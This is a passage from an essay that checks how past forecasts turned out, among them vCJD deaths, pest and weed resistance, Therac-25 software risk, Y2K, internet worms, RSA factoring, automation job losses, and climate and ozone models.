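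Each year without a surge in deaths made the slow, large epidemics less plausible. The upper limit on projected deaths fell from 50,000 in 2001 to 540 in 2003, according to FoodNavigator's *vCJD research uncovers new findings* (2003). *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, the source of the second figure, gave a best estimate of 40 further deaths, with a 95% range of 9 to 540. When the researchers also used tests of stored appendixes for signs of infection, the best estimate rose to 100 and the range to 10–2,600.

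Britain has recorded 178 deaths from vCJD, about 57 of them after 2002. The two best estimates made in 2003 fell on either side of 57, and both ranges contained it. *New predictions for vCJD numbers* (Thomas, Newby and Zwissler, 2003) put the most likely total at 130, which was too low but correctly in the hundreds. The range from 2000 also contained the result. It reflected how little anyone knew, but it ran from dozens of deaths to the population of a city, which gave a government very little help in deciding how much to spend.

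Newspapers tended to report the top of the range. In January 2002 Farmers Weekly's *CJD from sheep could kill thousands* (2002) reported that up to 150,000 people could die if BSE turned up in British sheep. The bottom of that range was 110, and surveys never found BSE in the national flock. The modellers had estimated deaths only for the case in which sheep were infected, so it would be unfair to count the 150,000 as a failed prediction.

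The toll was low partly because Britain began banning the riskiest cattle organs from human food in 1989. Thomas and colleagues calculated that the early measures saved far more lives than the later ones. But the models of 2000 already accounted for such measures, so the bans do not explain why deaths were far below 136,000. The toll may still rise, because nearly all the victims shared one genetic type, found in about 40% of the British population, and people with other types may incubate the disease for longer. Clarke and Ghani (2007) modelled spread through blood transfusions and found that a large or self-sustaining epidemic was possible but unlikely.

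### Resistance to engineered crops

Farmers began planting two kinds of engineered crop widely in 1996. One makes an insect poison naturally produced by the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), and the other survives the weedkiller glyphosate. The danger was that insects would evolve resistance to the poison and weeds to glyphosate, a process that population genetics describes well.

Suppose one in 1,000 copies of an insect gene gives resistance to Bt. If an insect needs two copies to survive, only one in a million will (0.001 × 0.001), compared with about one in 500 if one copy is enough. Modelers therefore suggested making crops poisonous enough to kill insects with one copy, and planting "refuges" of ordinary crops nearby. The rare survivors would then mostly mate with vulnerable insects from the refuge and have offspring that the crop could kill.

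Field results broadly agreed with the models. In 2013 the entomologist Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues reviewed 77 studies and found that resistance had substantially reduced the crops' effectiveness against some populations of five of 13 major pests. Resistance evolved more slowly where the gene for it was rare, insects needed two copies to be resistant, and refuges were plentiful. The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, stayed vulnerable in Arizona, where farmers planted refuges, but became resistant in India, where most farmers did not. The models were better at predicting what would speed up resistance than when it would appear, which depends on how common the resistance gene was before anyone planted the crop.

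In 1997 scientists at Monsanto, which sold both glyphosate and the crops that tolerate it, made a verbal argument that glyphosate-resistant weeds were unlikely to become a serious problem. They noted that farmers had used the herbicide for over 20 years with almost no resistance, and that laboratory attempts to breed resistant plants had mostly failed. The plant scientist Jonathan Gressel had warned in 1996 that the obstacles to resistance were weaker than people claimed. The Monsanto forecast proved wrong within a few years, when resistant horseweed appeared in American soybean fields. More than 50 weed species now have resistant populations somewhere in the world. Some Palmer amaranth plants survive by carrying over 100 copies of the gene whose product glyphosate blocks, a form of resistance missing from the Monsanto argument. The 20-year record was also a poor guide because the new crops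 let farmers spray much more glyphosate, over whole fields, year after year.

### A bet on catastrophe

The astronomer Martin Rees predicted in 2002 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident as harmful as an attack. He made a verbal argument that biotechnology would soon give thousands or even millions of people the means to cause a disaster, and that no system of rules could stop all of them. Rees was not a biologist, but he recalled in an article quoted in Mind Matters' *A science wager predicted COVID* that some better-informed colleagues thought a catastrophe even more likely than he did. In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him, arguing that people overestimate the risk of disasters they can easily imagine. The Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets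 and predictions about 02020* gives the stake as $400.

The bet specified a number, a deadline and a cause, so it looked much easier to score than Perrow's "at some time". Reported deaths from COVID-19 passed a million in September 2020, and about two million more people died in the first half of 2021. The pandemic met the bet's conditions on size and date, but the winner depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan or passed naturally from animals to people. UnHerd noted in 2021 that the bet's period had ended without a settlement. American intelligence agencies have since disagreed about the origin, mostly with low confidence. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, wrote in The Spectator's *Wuhan wager* that he expected Rees to pay and thought this would be the wrong result.

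Even proof of a laboratory accident would support only part of Rees's case. It would show that a research institute could start a pandemic by mistake, the risk Lipsitch and Inglesby had tried to calculate, but not that millions of people had gained the power to start one on purpose.

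## How did forecasts of computer failures, attacks and job losses turn out?

Forecasters got much quicker feedback about computers than about nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, because software fails often, new attacks appear every year, and anyone can check a claim to have broken a code. Calculations did well when they described a process that engineers understood, such as a worm spreading through a network, and very badly when they estimated the probability of undiscovered programming errors. Verbal warnings were usually right that a weakness existed, but several greatly exaggerated the harm.

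### Errors in life-critical software

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer patients with beams of electrons or X-rays. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, which physically blocked an unsafe beam, but in the Therac-25 AECL left most of that job to software. In March 1983 its engineers completed a fault tree for the machine. They estimated a one in 100 billion chance that the computer would select the wrong beam energy and a four in a billion chance that it would select the wrong mode. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, found no justification for either number.

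Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died as a result. In Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays instead of electrons and corrected it within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software missed the correction, and the patient received roughly 100 times the intended dose. The engineers had left this kind of error out of their fault tree because they assumed that testing had dealt with programming mistakes. They counted only faulty hardware and random disturbances such as electrical noise. Their estimate of one in 100 billion may have been fair for those causes.

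AECL had already made another bad estimate. After an accident in Ontario in July 1985, it blamed a switch, changed the design and announced that the hazard had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. Four more patients then received overdoses.

In a new analysis after the accidents, AECL assumed one failure per 10,000 hours for every kind of software error, based on the machine's past performance. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* compares this to giving every possible fault in a car the same failure rate. AECL also hired a consultant to read the code, who found no errors in the parts that controlled beam energy and scanning. But the code was too complex to inspire much confidence, so AECL added interlocks that worked without the computer. AECL's best decision therefore came from the verbal argument that the machine had to be safe even if the software failed, because nobody could tell how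 reliable the software was.

More testing could not have produced a trustworthy figure of one in 100 billion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), worked out how much testing a typical aviation requirement would take:

1. The software may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight.
2. If failures come at a steady rate, the average time to a failure is 10 hours ÷ 0.000000001, or 10 billion hours. That is 1.14 million years.
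3. Testing 10,000 copies at once cuts the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

Fixing bugs as they appear is too slow to bring a program up to the aviation standard. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the standard. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures.

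Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is then:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An assessor can claim a higher chance only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable. The final number is then mostly a judgement, however much testing came before it.

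Some engineers hoped to avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the output that most versions agreed on. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the versions fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

These results still allow software to be more reliable than anyone can show in advance. Bell's American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but engineers knew this only because many copies had run for years. The aviation standard is not absurdly strict either. Littlewood and Strigini estimated that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

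Faster computers have since made it possible to simulate far more hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers can be trusted. They note that requirements had meanwhile become stricter. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for a similar system 20 years earlier.

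### Parnas on missile defence

The software engineer David Parnas had made much of this case in words in 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. Parnas argued that the programmers could not know in advance what weapons and decoys they would face, that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions, and that a battle would be over before anyone could fix an error. He also argued that large programs always contain serious errors when people first use them, and the first real use of this one would be in a nuclear war. He concluded that the United States could never trust the shield enough to give up its own missiles.

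Other computer scientists replied that the software would be difficult but that a determined effort could succeed. Twenty years later, in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, Halpern (2005) still listed among the main arguments against missile defence that it would need perfect software, which is unattainable, and called this argument "straightforward and even plausible".

The United States never built the shield, so Parnas's conclusion had no direct test. A smaller system did fail in the way he described. In February 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. According to the US General Accounting Office, a timing error in the software grew the longer the system ran, and this battery had been running for 100 hours, much longer than its designers had expected. The corrected software arrived the next day. Israel's Iron Dome,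 by contrast, has intercepted thousands of short-range rockets. But its engineers could learn from repeated real attacks, which Parnas thought the designers of a nuclear shield could not do.

The calculations about testing support Parnas's claim that the shield could not be trusted, but they do not show that it would have failed. His argument also depended on the shield's purpose. A defence that might not work is a poor reason to abandon nuclear deterrence, but it could still save many lives if deterrence failed.

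### The year 2000

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Forecasters knew the cause and the date, and disagreed only about how much harm would result. Some writers expected power cuts, bank failures and the collapse of society. Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank's American securities business, put the chance of a global recession at 70%. The consulting firm Gartner predicted that repairs would cost $300–600 billion worldwide.

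The spending forecast was roughly right. Later estimates put spending at about $100 billion in the United States and $300 billion or more worldwide. Very little went wrong on the day. An American spy-satellite system lost much of its output for several days, and in Sheffield, England, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 wrongly received low-risk results for Down's syndrome. The recession Yardeni predicted did not happen, and the world economy grew by more than 4% in 2000.

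The Y2K repairs may have prevented the disaster, so the forecasts are best tested against places that made fewer repairs. The Australian economist John Quiggin and other critics pointed out that Italy, Russia and many small businesses had started late or done little, yet had hardly more trouble than countries that had spent heavily. This is good evidence against the forecasts of collapse, but there are other possible explanations. Russia depended less on computers, and software companies sent the same corrected programs to all their customers, including those who had done little to prepare. Late starters could also learn from others which machines did not need fixing. These explanations work less well for Italy, which had modern banks and utilities.

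The Y2K warnings probably helped prevent some of the failures they predicted and exaggerated the risk of others. Programmers found and fixed real errors in billing, payroll and pension systems, and many of those errors would have produced wrong results. But the most frightening predictions concerned chips inside power stations and other equipment, and most of those chips did not use the year for anything important. Nobody had a good model of how errors in individual programs would combine to make the economy fail.

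### Worms and a "cyber Pearl Harbor"

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled worms with the equation that epidemiologists use for a simple infection:

rate of change of a = K × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and K is the number of new victims each infected machine finds per hour at the start. Growth is exponential at first and slows as the worm runs out of victims. A K of about 1.8 fitted Code Red, a worm that infected some 359,000 machines in July 2001. The researchers then simulated worms that searched more efficiently and found one could reach most vulnerable machines in under 15 minutes.

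In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of its roughly 75,000 victims within ten minutes. A week later Long (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, pointed out that the earlier paper had predicted a worm this fast. This was an unusually clear success for a model, although Slammer was fast partly for a different reason. The simulated worms saved time by using prepared lists of targets and dividing up the search. Slammer chose its targets at random, but it spread quickly because it fitted into a single small packet and did not have to wait for replies.

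The simple equation also left out network congestion, which slowed Slammer. The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and at that rate the worm would have reached 90% of its victims in under three minutes, but its own traffic clogged the networks. After studying Slammer, Staniford, Moore and colleagues, in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, revised an earlier estimate that the fastest possible worm could infect a million machines in 30 seconds. In their new simulation, a worm reached 95% of them in about half a second. Nobody is known to have released such a worm.

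The equation predicts how fast a worm will spread once it is released, but not how often worms will be released or how much damage they will do. Slammer contained no instructions to destroy data, but it disabled cash machines, disrupted flights, and knocked out a safety display for almost five hours at an Ohio nuclear plant whose reactor was shut down at the time. Staniford and colleagues had also calculated that a worm could take over more than 10 million machines. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, may have infected nearly that many, but its creators made little use of it.

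Verbal warnings about cyberattacks went much further. In 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau told Congress that badly protected computers were an "electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". In 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. Cyberattacks have proved able to do much of what these warnings described. The Stuxnet worm had already wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges by 2010, hackers cut power to some 225,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in 2015, and the NotPetya attack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a ransomware attack on a blood-testing company had contributed to a patient's death.

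By late 2026, however, no cyberattack was known to have killed people on anything like the scale of Pearl Harbor, where about 2,400 Americans died. As with nuclear war, 35 years without such an attack is evidence against a high yearly risk but not a low one. The chance of going that long without one would be about 2.5% if the yearly risk were 10%, and 49% if it were 2%.

Many of these warnings inferred what attackers would do from what they could do, as Healey did with the spread of nuclear weapons. But criminals generally want money, spies want to stay hidden, and a government that could black out an enemy's cities has to expect retaliation. The political scientist Thomas Rid made this kind of argument in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), predicting that cyberattacks would remain tools of espionage, sabotage and subversion. His argument was also verbal, and so far it has held up better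 than the warnings.

### How long until somebody breaks the code?

The RSA method of encryption, invented in 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number, which means finding the two primes that were multiplied to make it. That August, *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129, along with an estimate that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers contributed computing time between September 1993 and April 1994, according to *Integer factorization records*, and RSA-129 was factored 17 years after it was published.

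The usual explanation is that mathematicians found better methods and computers became faster. Both are true, but the inventors' own formula was much better than the famous estimate. In their 1978 paper they gave the number of steps needed to factor n with the best method they knew as:

e^√(ln n × ln ln n)

For RSA-129, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, or some 20,000 years at a million steps per second. The published estimate of 40 quadrillion years is two trillion times longer, so it must have assumed a far slower method or contained a mistake. The volunteers' computers ran about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ instructions, which would take one machine roughly 5,000 years at a million instructions per second. Steps and instructions are not quite the same thing, but the formula was close. Its conversion into years failed because it assumed one computer of the 1970s, and the volunteers had some 1,600 newer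 ones. The inventors also recommended 200-digit numbers for safety, and nobody factored a 200-digit challenge number until 2005.

A later forecast erred in the opposite direction. The team that factored a 768-bit number in December 2009 thought it "not unreasonable" to expect academics to factor a 1024-bit number within a decade, as quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *768-bit RSA key factored* (2010). They reasoned that 768 bits had been several thousand times harder to factor than 512 bits, which had been factored ten years earlier, and that 1024 bits would be only about a thousand times harder than 768. But by February 2020 the record was only 829 bits. The trend depended on somebody paying for ever larger computations, and academics probably had little reason to do so.

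Progress then resumed suddenly, with two records in September 2026 that Ivezic (2026) describes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The first was an 862-bit number. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the factors of the second, an 896-bit number, which he found with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. The run took ten days on up to 2,048 graphics processors, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). It used a known factoring method, and the gain came from adapting existing software to faster hardware.

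Factoring a 1024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work, or roughly ten months on the same machines. It may soon take less. Kovacs (2026) reported in November, in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, that the agents had found two ways to reduce the work needed to attack 1024-bit keys. Keys of 2048 bits, the usual minimum today, remain secure. Breaking one would take about 35 billion times as much work as the September record, according to the formula for the current method, or around a trillion years on one graphics processor.

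That estimate resembles the 1977 one but has better support. Researchers have spent decades looking for a faster factoring method for ordinary computers, and the basic method still in use dates from around 1990. The formula still doesn't measure the chance that somebody will find a better method or build a large quantum computer, which could factor such numbers quickly. American standards officials plan to phase out RSA by 2035, which is sensible because the estimate holds only if neither happens.

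### The 47% of jobs at risk

In 1964 a group of American academics and activists called the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution warned President Johnson that automation would soon break the link between jobs and income. Unemployment fell from about 5% that year to 3.5% in 1969. The committee explained plausibly how machines replace workers, but gave too little weight to the new jobs a growing economy would create.

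Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford produced a number for the same fear in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They concluded that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They made the estimate as follows:

1. At a workshop, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt surest about.
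2. They described each occupation with nine scores from a government database, covering traits such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.
3. A statistical program learned which scores went with which label, then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
4. They counted the workers in every occupation with a probability above 70%.

The program reproduced the labels well, with an area under the curve of almost 0.9. But this shows only that it could reproduce the researchers' opinions, since nobody had yet observed which jobs machines would take over. The quantitative model was built on 70 judgements, each recorded as zero or one. It estimated what technology could do, and Frey and Osborne explicitly declined to predict how many jobs would disappear, though many news reports ignored this.

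The result depended heavily on treating each occupation as a single unit. Two people with the same job title may do quite different work, so in 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used survey data on individual workers' tasks. They estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

The table compares some of the 2013 probabilities with rounded US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for changes in American employment over the following decade.

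| Occupation | Probability of automation | Employment, 2013–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | Fell by more than half |
| Bank tellers | 98% | Fell by about a third |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | Rose by about a quarter |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 79% | Rose by more than a quarter |

Total American employment rose by more than 20 million over the same period, and there was no mass unemployment by late 2026. The ranking of occupations by risk was more accurate than the 47% estimate. An OECD study of 21 countries, which used a later risk measure built on the same approach, found that employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations between 2012 and 2019 and by 18% in low-risk ones. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" does not end until 2033, so their claim about what technology can do could still prove right.

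Their most interesting error may concern an occupation they rated as safe. The model gave applications software developers a 4% probability of automation. In 2025 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by more than a tenth relative to other workers since late 2022. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused. The researchers at the 2013 workshop had regarded originality as an obstacle to automation, and the program applied that belief to hundreds of occupations they had not discussed.

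## Why did climate models hold up while ozone models missed the ozone hole?

Frey and Osborne's program could learn only from researchers' opinions, but models of the atmosphere rest on physics and chemistry that scientists can test in a laboratory. Climate models have forecast global warming fairly well since 1970, but ozone models missed the ozone hole. In early 1984, official estimates put the eventual ozone loss at a few percent, sometime in the next century, but by then about 40% of the ozone over part of Antarctica was already disappearing each spring. The Earth's average temperature depends mainly on an energy balance that even a crude model can capture, whereas the ozone hole depended on a few reactions that the models left out.

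### From carbon dioxide to degrees

The Earth absorbs sunlight and gives off energy to space as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of this infrared, so adding more lets less energy escape, and the surface warms until the outgoing energy matches the absorbed sunlight again. Climate scientists call the initial imbalance a "forcing". Doubling the carbon dioxide gives a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre, which by itself would warm the surface by a little over 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more infrared. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald included this effect in a model of a single column of air and got about 2.3°C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide.

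Every doubling adds roughly the same forcing, so a modeller in the 1970s could turn a forecast of carbon dioxide into a forecast of temperature with one line:

warming = S × log₂(C ÷ C₀)

S is the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, C₀ is the starting concentration and C is the later one. The concentration rose from about 326 to 370 parts per million between 1970 and 2000, or 0.18 of a doubling. With S at 2.3°C, the formula gives about 0.4°C of warming, and the world warmed by about 0.5°C. A modeller in 1970 also had to predict the concentration in 2000.

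### How 17 projections turned out

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with observed temperatures up to 2017 at the latest. It also examined one from 2007 but left it out of the main count because ten years of data were too few. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% range for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

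This test mixes up two kinds of error. A modeller may misjudge how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or may get that right and misjudge how much gas people will emit. To separate them, Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming per unit of forcing, scaled to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Suppose a model projects 0.9°C of warming from 1.5 extra watts per square metre, but emissions grow more slowly and the world warms by 0.6°C from 1.0 watt. The temperature forecast is 50% too high, but both cases imply 2.2°C of warming per doubling of CO2, so the error came from the emissions assumption and not the model's physics. Judged by warming relative to the extra watts, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

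The best-known example is the projection that James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988. The scenario he considered most plausible overestimated the later warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real one, mainly because it included too much methane and too many chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related gases, which governments restricted to protect the ozone layer. Correcting for this leaves an overestimate of about 21% (1.54 ÷ 1.27), which is within the uncertainty. When one of the four researchers, Gavin Schmidt, summarised the results in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replied that the results confirmed Hansen's forecasts had predicted too much warming. He was right about the temperature forecasts, but a government deciding whether to cut emissions mostly needs to know how much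 warming a given amount of gas would cause, and Hansen's model predicted that much better.

The 14 out of 17 result still somewhat overstates how good the physics was. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average score for temperature was 0.69 with or without the correction for forcing, because the correction raised some scores and lowered others. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection fell from 0.91 to 0.41, because he had made the climate too sensitive and the forcing too weak, and the errors had cancelled. Several other early modellers ignored the way oceans delay warming, which raised their projections, but also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which lowered them. The 17 projections also aren't independent, since five of them came from two papers by Hansen's group.

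Even so, the early climate modellers deserve a lot of credit for forecasting a shift from cooling to warming. In 1970 scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so extrapolating from recent temperatures would have predicted more cooling. Simple extrapolation did well in the studies of technology costs, but here the modellers did better because they understood what causes warming.

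### Forecasts of cooling and of little warming

A few scientists expected cooling. In 2008 Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck reviewed the research papers on future climate published from 1965 to 1979 and found seven that predicted cooling, 44 that predicted warming and 20 that took neither side. Magazine stories about a coming ice age gave the cooling papers far more attention than their number deserved.

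The most famous paper on global cooling used a model. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that a fourfold increase in haze from pollution could cool the world by as much as 3.5°C, perhaps enough to start an ice age. Their model also gave too little warming from carbon dioxide, and theirs was the only one of the 17 projections to fail for that reason. Schmidt says this was mainly because the model did not let the upper atmosphere adjust to the extra gas and ignored the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider pointed out the problem himself in 1975, and in 1981 he and Starley Thompson published a much more accurate projection.

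Later sceptics relied more on verbal arguments. The meteorologist Richard Lindzen said in 1989 that greenhouse warming over the next century was unlikely to become as large as natural variation. He argued that stronger tropical storms would dry the upper air and so reduce the warming caused by water vapour. The mechanism was a reasonable one to propose, but satellite measurements have since shown the upper air getting moister as it warms. The world has warmed by more than half a degree since then, though "natural variation" is vague enough that people can still dispute whether his forecast was wrong.

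In 2005 the solar physicists Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev bet the climate modeller James Annan $10,000 that a weakening Sun would make 2012–2017 cooler than 1998–2003. The Sun did weaken, but the later period was more than 0.2°C warmer. They had identified a real cause of cooling but had not used a model to calculate how its effect compared with that of carbon dioxide, which is the kind of comparison models are good for.

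### Sea level and ice sheets

Climate modellers have projected temperature more accurately than ice. In 1996 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected that the seas would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years. They rose by 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, which reports a 2025 evaluation by Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues. But "spot on" is too generous, because the projection was close partly through offsetting errors. The IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, and since the total was only about 1 centimetre too low, it must have overestimated the other contributions by about 1 centimetre.

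Scientists in 1996 knew little about how warm ocean water could melt Antarctic ice from below and destabilise it, and Greenland's ice has also flowed into the sea faster than they expected. This has had little effect on the accuracy of sea-level projections so far, because ice sheets contributed a modest share of the rise, but the effect could be very large later. The IPCC still has low confidence in projections of some ice-sheet processes, and shows their possible effect as a separate curve above its main projections. Slangen (2022) found that the IPCC's 2013 sea-level projections agreed closely with observations for 2007–2018, but 11 years of agreement is very weak evidence about a collapse that might begin decades from now.

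More detailed models are not always more accurate. Some of the newest project more than 5°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which is hard to reconcile with evidence from past climates, and the IPCC corrected for them in its 2021 report. In 2023 the world was about 0.2°C warmer than researchers had expected, and Schmidt wrote the following March that they could not fully explain the difference.

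### Ten years of ozone estimates

Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air above about 12 kilometres, blocks most of the Sun's ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of it. CFCs barely react with anything near the ground, so they survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone (O₃) in two steps:

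- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Sources differ on how much ozone loss the two chemists predicted. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) gives 7–13% over a century, while the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) gives 20–30%. The official estimates that followed rose, fell and then rose again. The table's figures for these estimates come from Jacobs's *New assessments of ozone depletion* (1980), NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, NASA's *Present State Of Knowledge Of The Upper Atmosphere* (1984) and the Los Angeles Times article.

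| Date | Body | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | National Academy of Sciences | 7.5% |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | 16.5% |
| March 1982 | National Academy of Sciences | 5–9% |
| January 1984 | NASA | 3.3–5.5% |
| February 1984 | National Academy of Sciences | 2–4% |
| January 1986 | NASA (draft) | 4.9–9.4% |

The estimates changed mainly because chemists kept remeasuring the rates of the roughly 200 reactions in the models. The net change in ozone was also a small difference between large opposing effects. In one calculation by Donald Wuebbles of Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, ozone fell by 30% in the upper stratosphere and rose by 10% lower down, for a net loss of 2%. These figures imply that the upper part held about 30% of the ozone, so if the gain lower down had been 5%, the net loss would have been 5.5%, nearly three times as large.

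The narrow range in NASA's 1984 estimate was also misleading. NASA explained that 3.3–5.5% reflected only the differences among its models and that the true uncertainty was larger. Models that share an omission can agree closely and all be wrong. NASA had skipped its usual large workshop that year because understanding of the key processes had not changed dramatically. In its more realistic scenarios, which included other gases, total ozone increased for the next few decades. A 1979 British government report had shown better judgment in saying that scientists understood too little for such estimates to mean much.

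The estimates also required a guess about how much CFC people would emit. NASA assumed that emissions would stay at their 1977 level, but Wuebbles said in 1986 that production had recently grown by about 10% a year. A 1985 report for the US Environmental Protection Agency put ozone loss at 26% by 2075 if production grew by 2.5% a year, and at up to 60% by the middle of the 21st century if it grew by 4.5%.

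### The reactions on cloud particles

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley had fallen by about 40%. Stolarski writes in *History of the study of atmospheric ozone* that models had implied any loss by then would be too small to detect. Donald Heath, who ran a NASA satellite instrument, recalled that his team had seen the low values and thought the instrument was faulty.

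Faster emissions or better reaction rates could not have produced such a hole in the models. They included only reactions between gases, which lock up most of the chlorine near the ozone layer in two harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). In that chemistry, chlorine does most of its damage about 40 kilometres up, but most ozone lies between 10 and 30 kilometres. Solomon (1999), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, describes what happens over Antarctica instead:

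1. In the dark of winter, the air gets colder than about −78°C, and thin clouds form 12–25 kilometres up.
2. The two harmless compounds meet on the cloud particles and react: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃. The nitric acid (HNO₃) tends to stay in the particles, which removes the nitrogen that would otherwise lock the chlorine up again.
3. When the Sun returns in spring, its light splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which turn into ClO as they destroy ozone.
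4. Pairs of ClO molecules join up, and sunlight breaks them apart and frees the chlorine to start again. This cycle causes about 75% of the loss in the hole, and reactions with bromine cause about 20%.

At an altitude of 20 kilometres, these reactions can destroy nearly all the ozone in 40–60 days. The hole appears over Antarctica because the air there is colder than over the Arctic and mixes less with warmer air. It appears in spring because the reactions need both cold and sunlight.

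Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986, when two other explanations were also taken seriously. Some researchers thought ozone-poor air was rising from below, and others thought a burst of solar activity had created nitrogen oxides that destroyed the ozone. Each explanation implied something different about the Antarctic air, so researchers could test them by measuring it. They found that the air was sinking and that nitrogen oxides were scarce. In September 1987, instruments on the ground and on aircraft detected about 100 times as much chlorine monoxide (ClO) as gas chemistry alone could explain.

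Scientists had some of the clues much earlier. The explorer Robert Falcon Scott described one of these clouds in his diary in 1911, and in 1978 John Noxon reported a sharp drop in nitrogen dioxide towards the poles that nobody could explain. Solomon thinks researchers might have predicted the hole if they had understood Noxon's result.

The ozone models were right about the gas chemistry they included. By the late 1990s the stratosphere had lost about 10% of its ozone at 40 kilometres, as they had predicted. Molina and Rowland were therefore right that CFCs would harm the ozone layer, and about much of the mechanism, but the modellers who quantified the damage missed the size, place and timing of the worst of it. Climate forecasts face a similar danger from ice sheets, where one poorly understood process could outweigh everything the modellers have got right.

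### Action before the numbers settled

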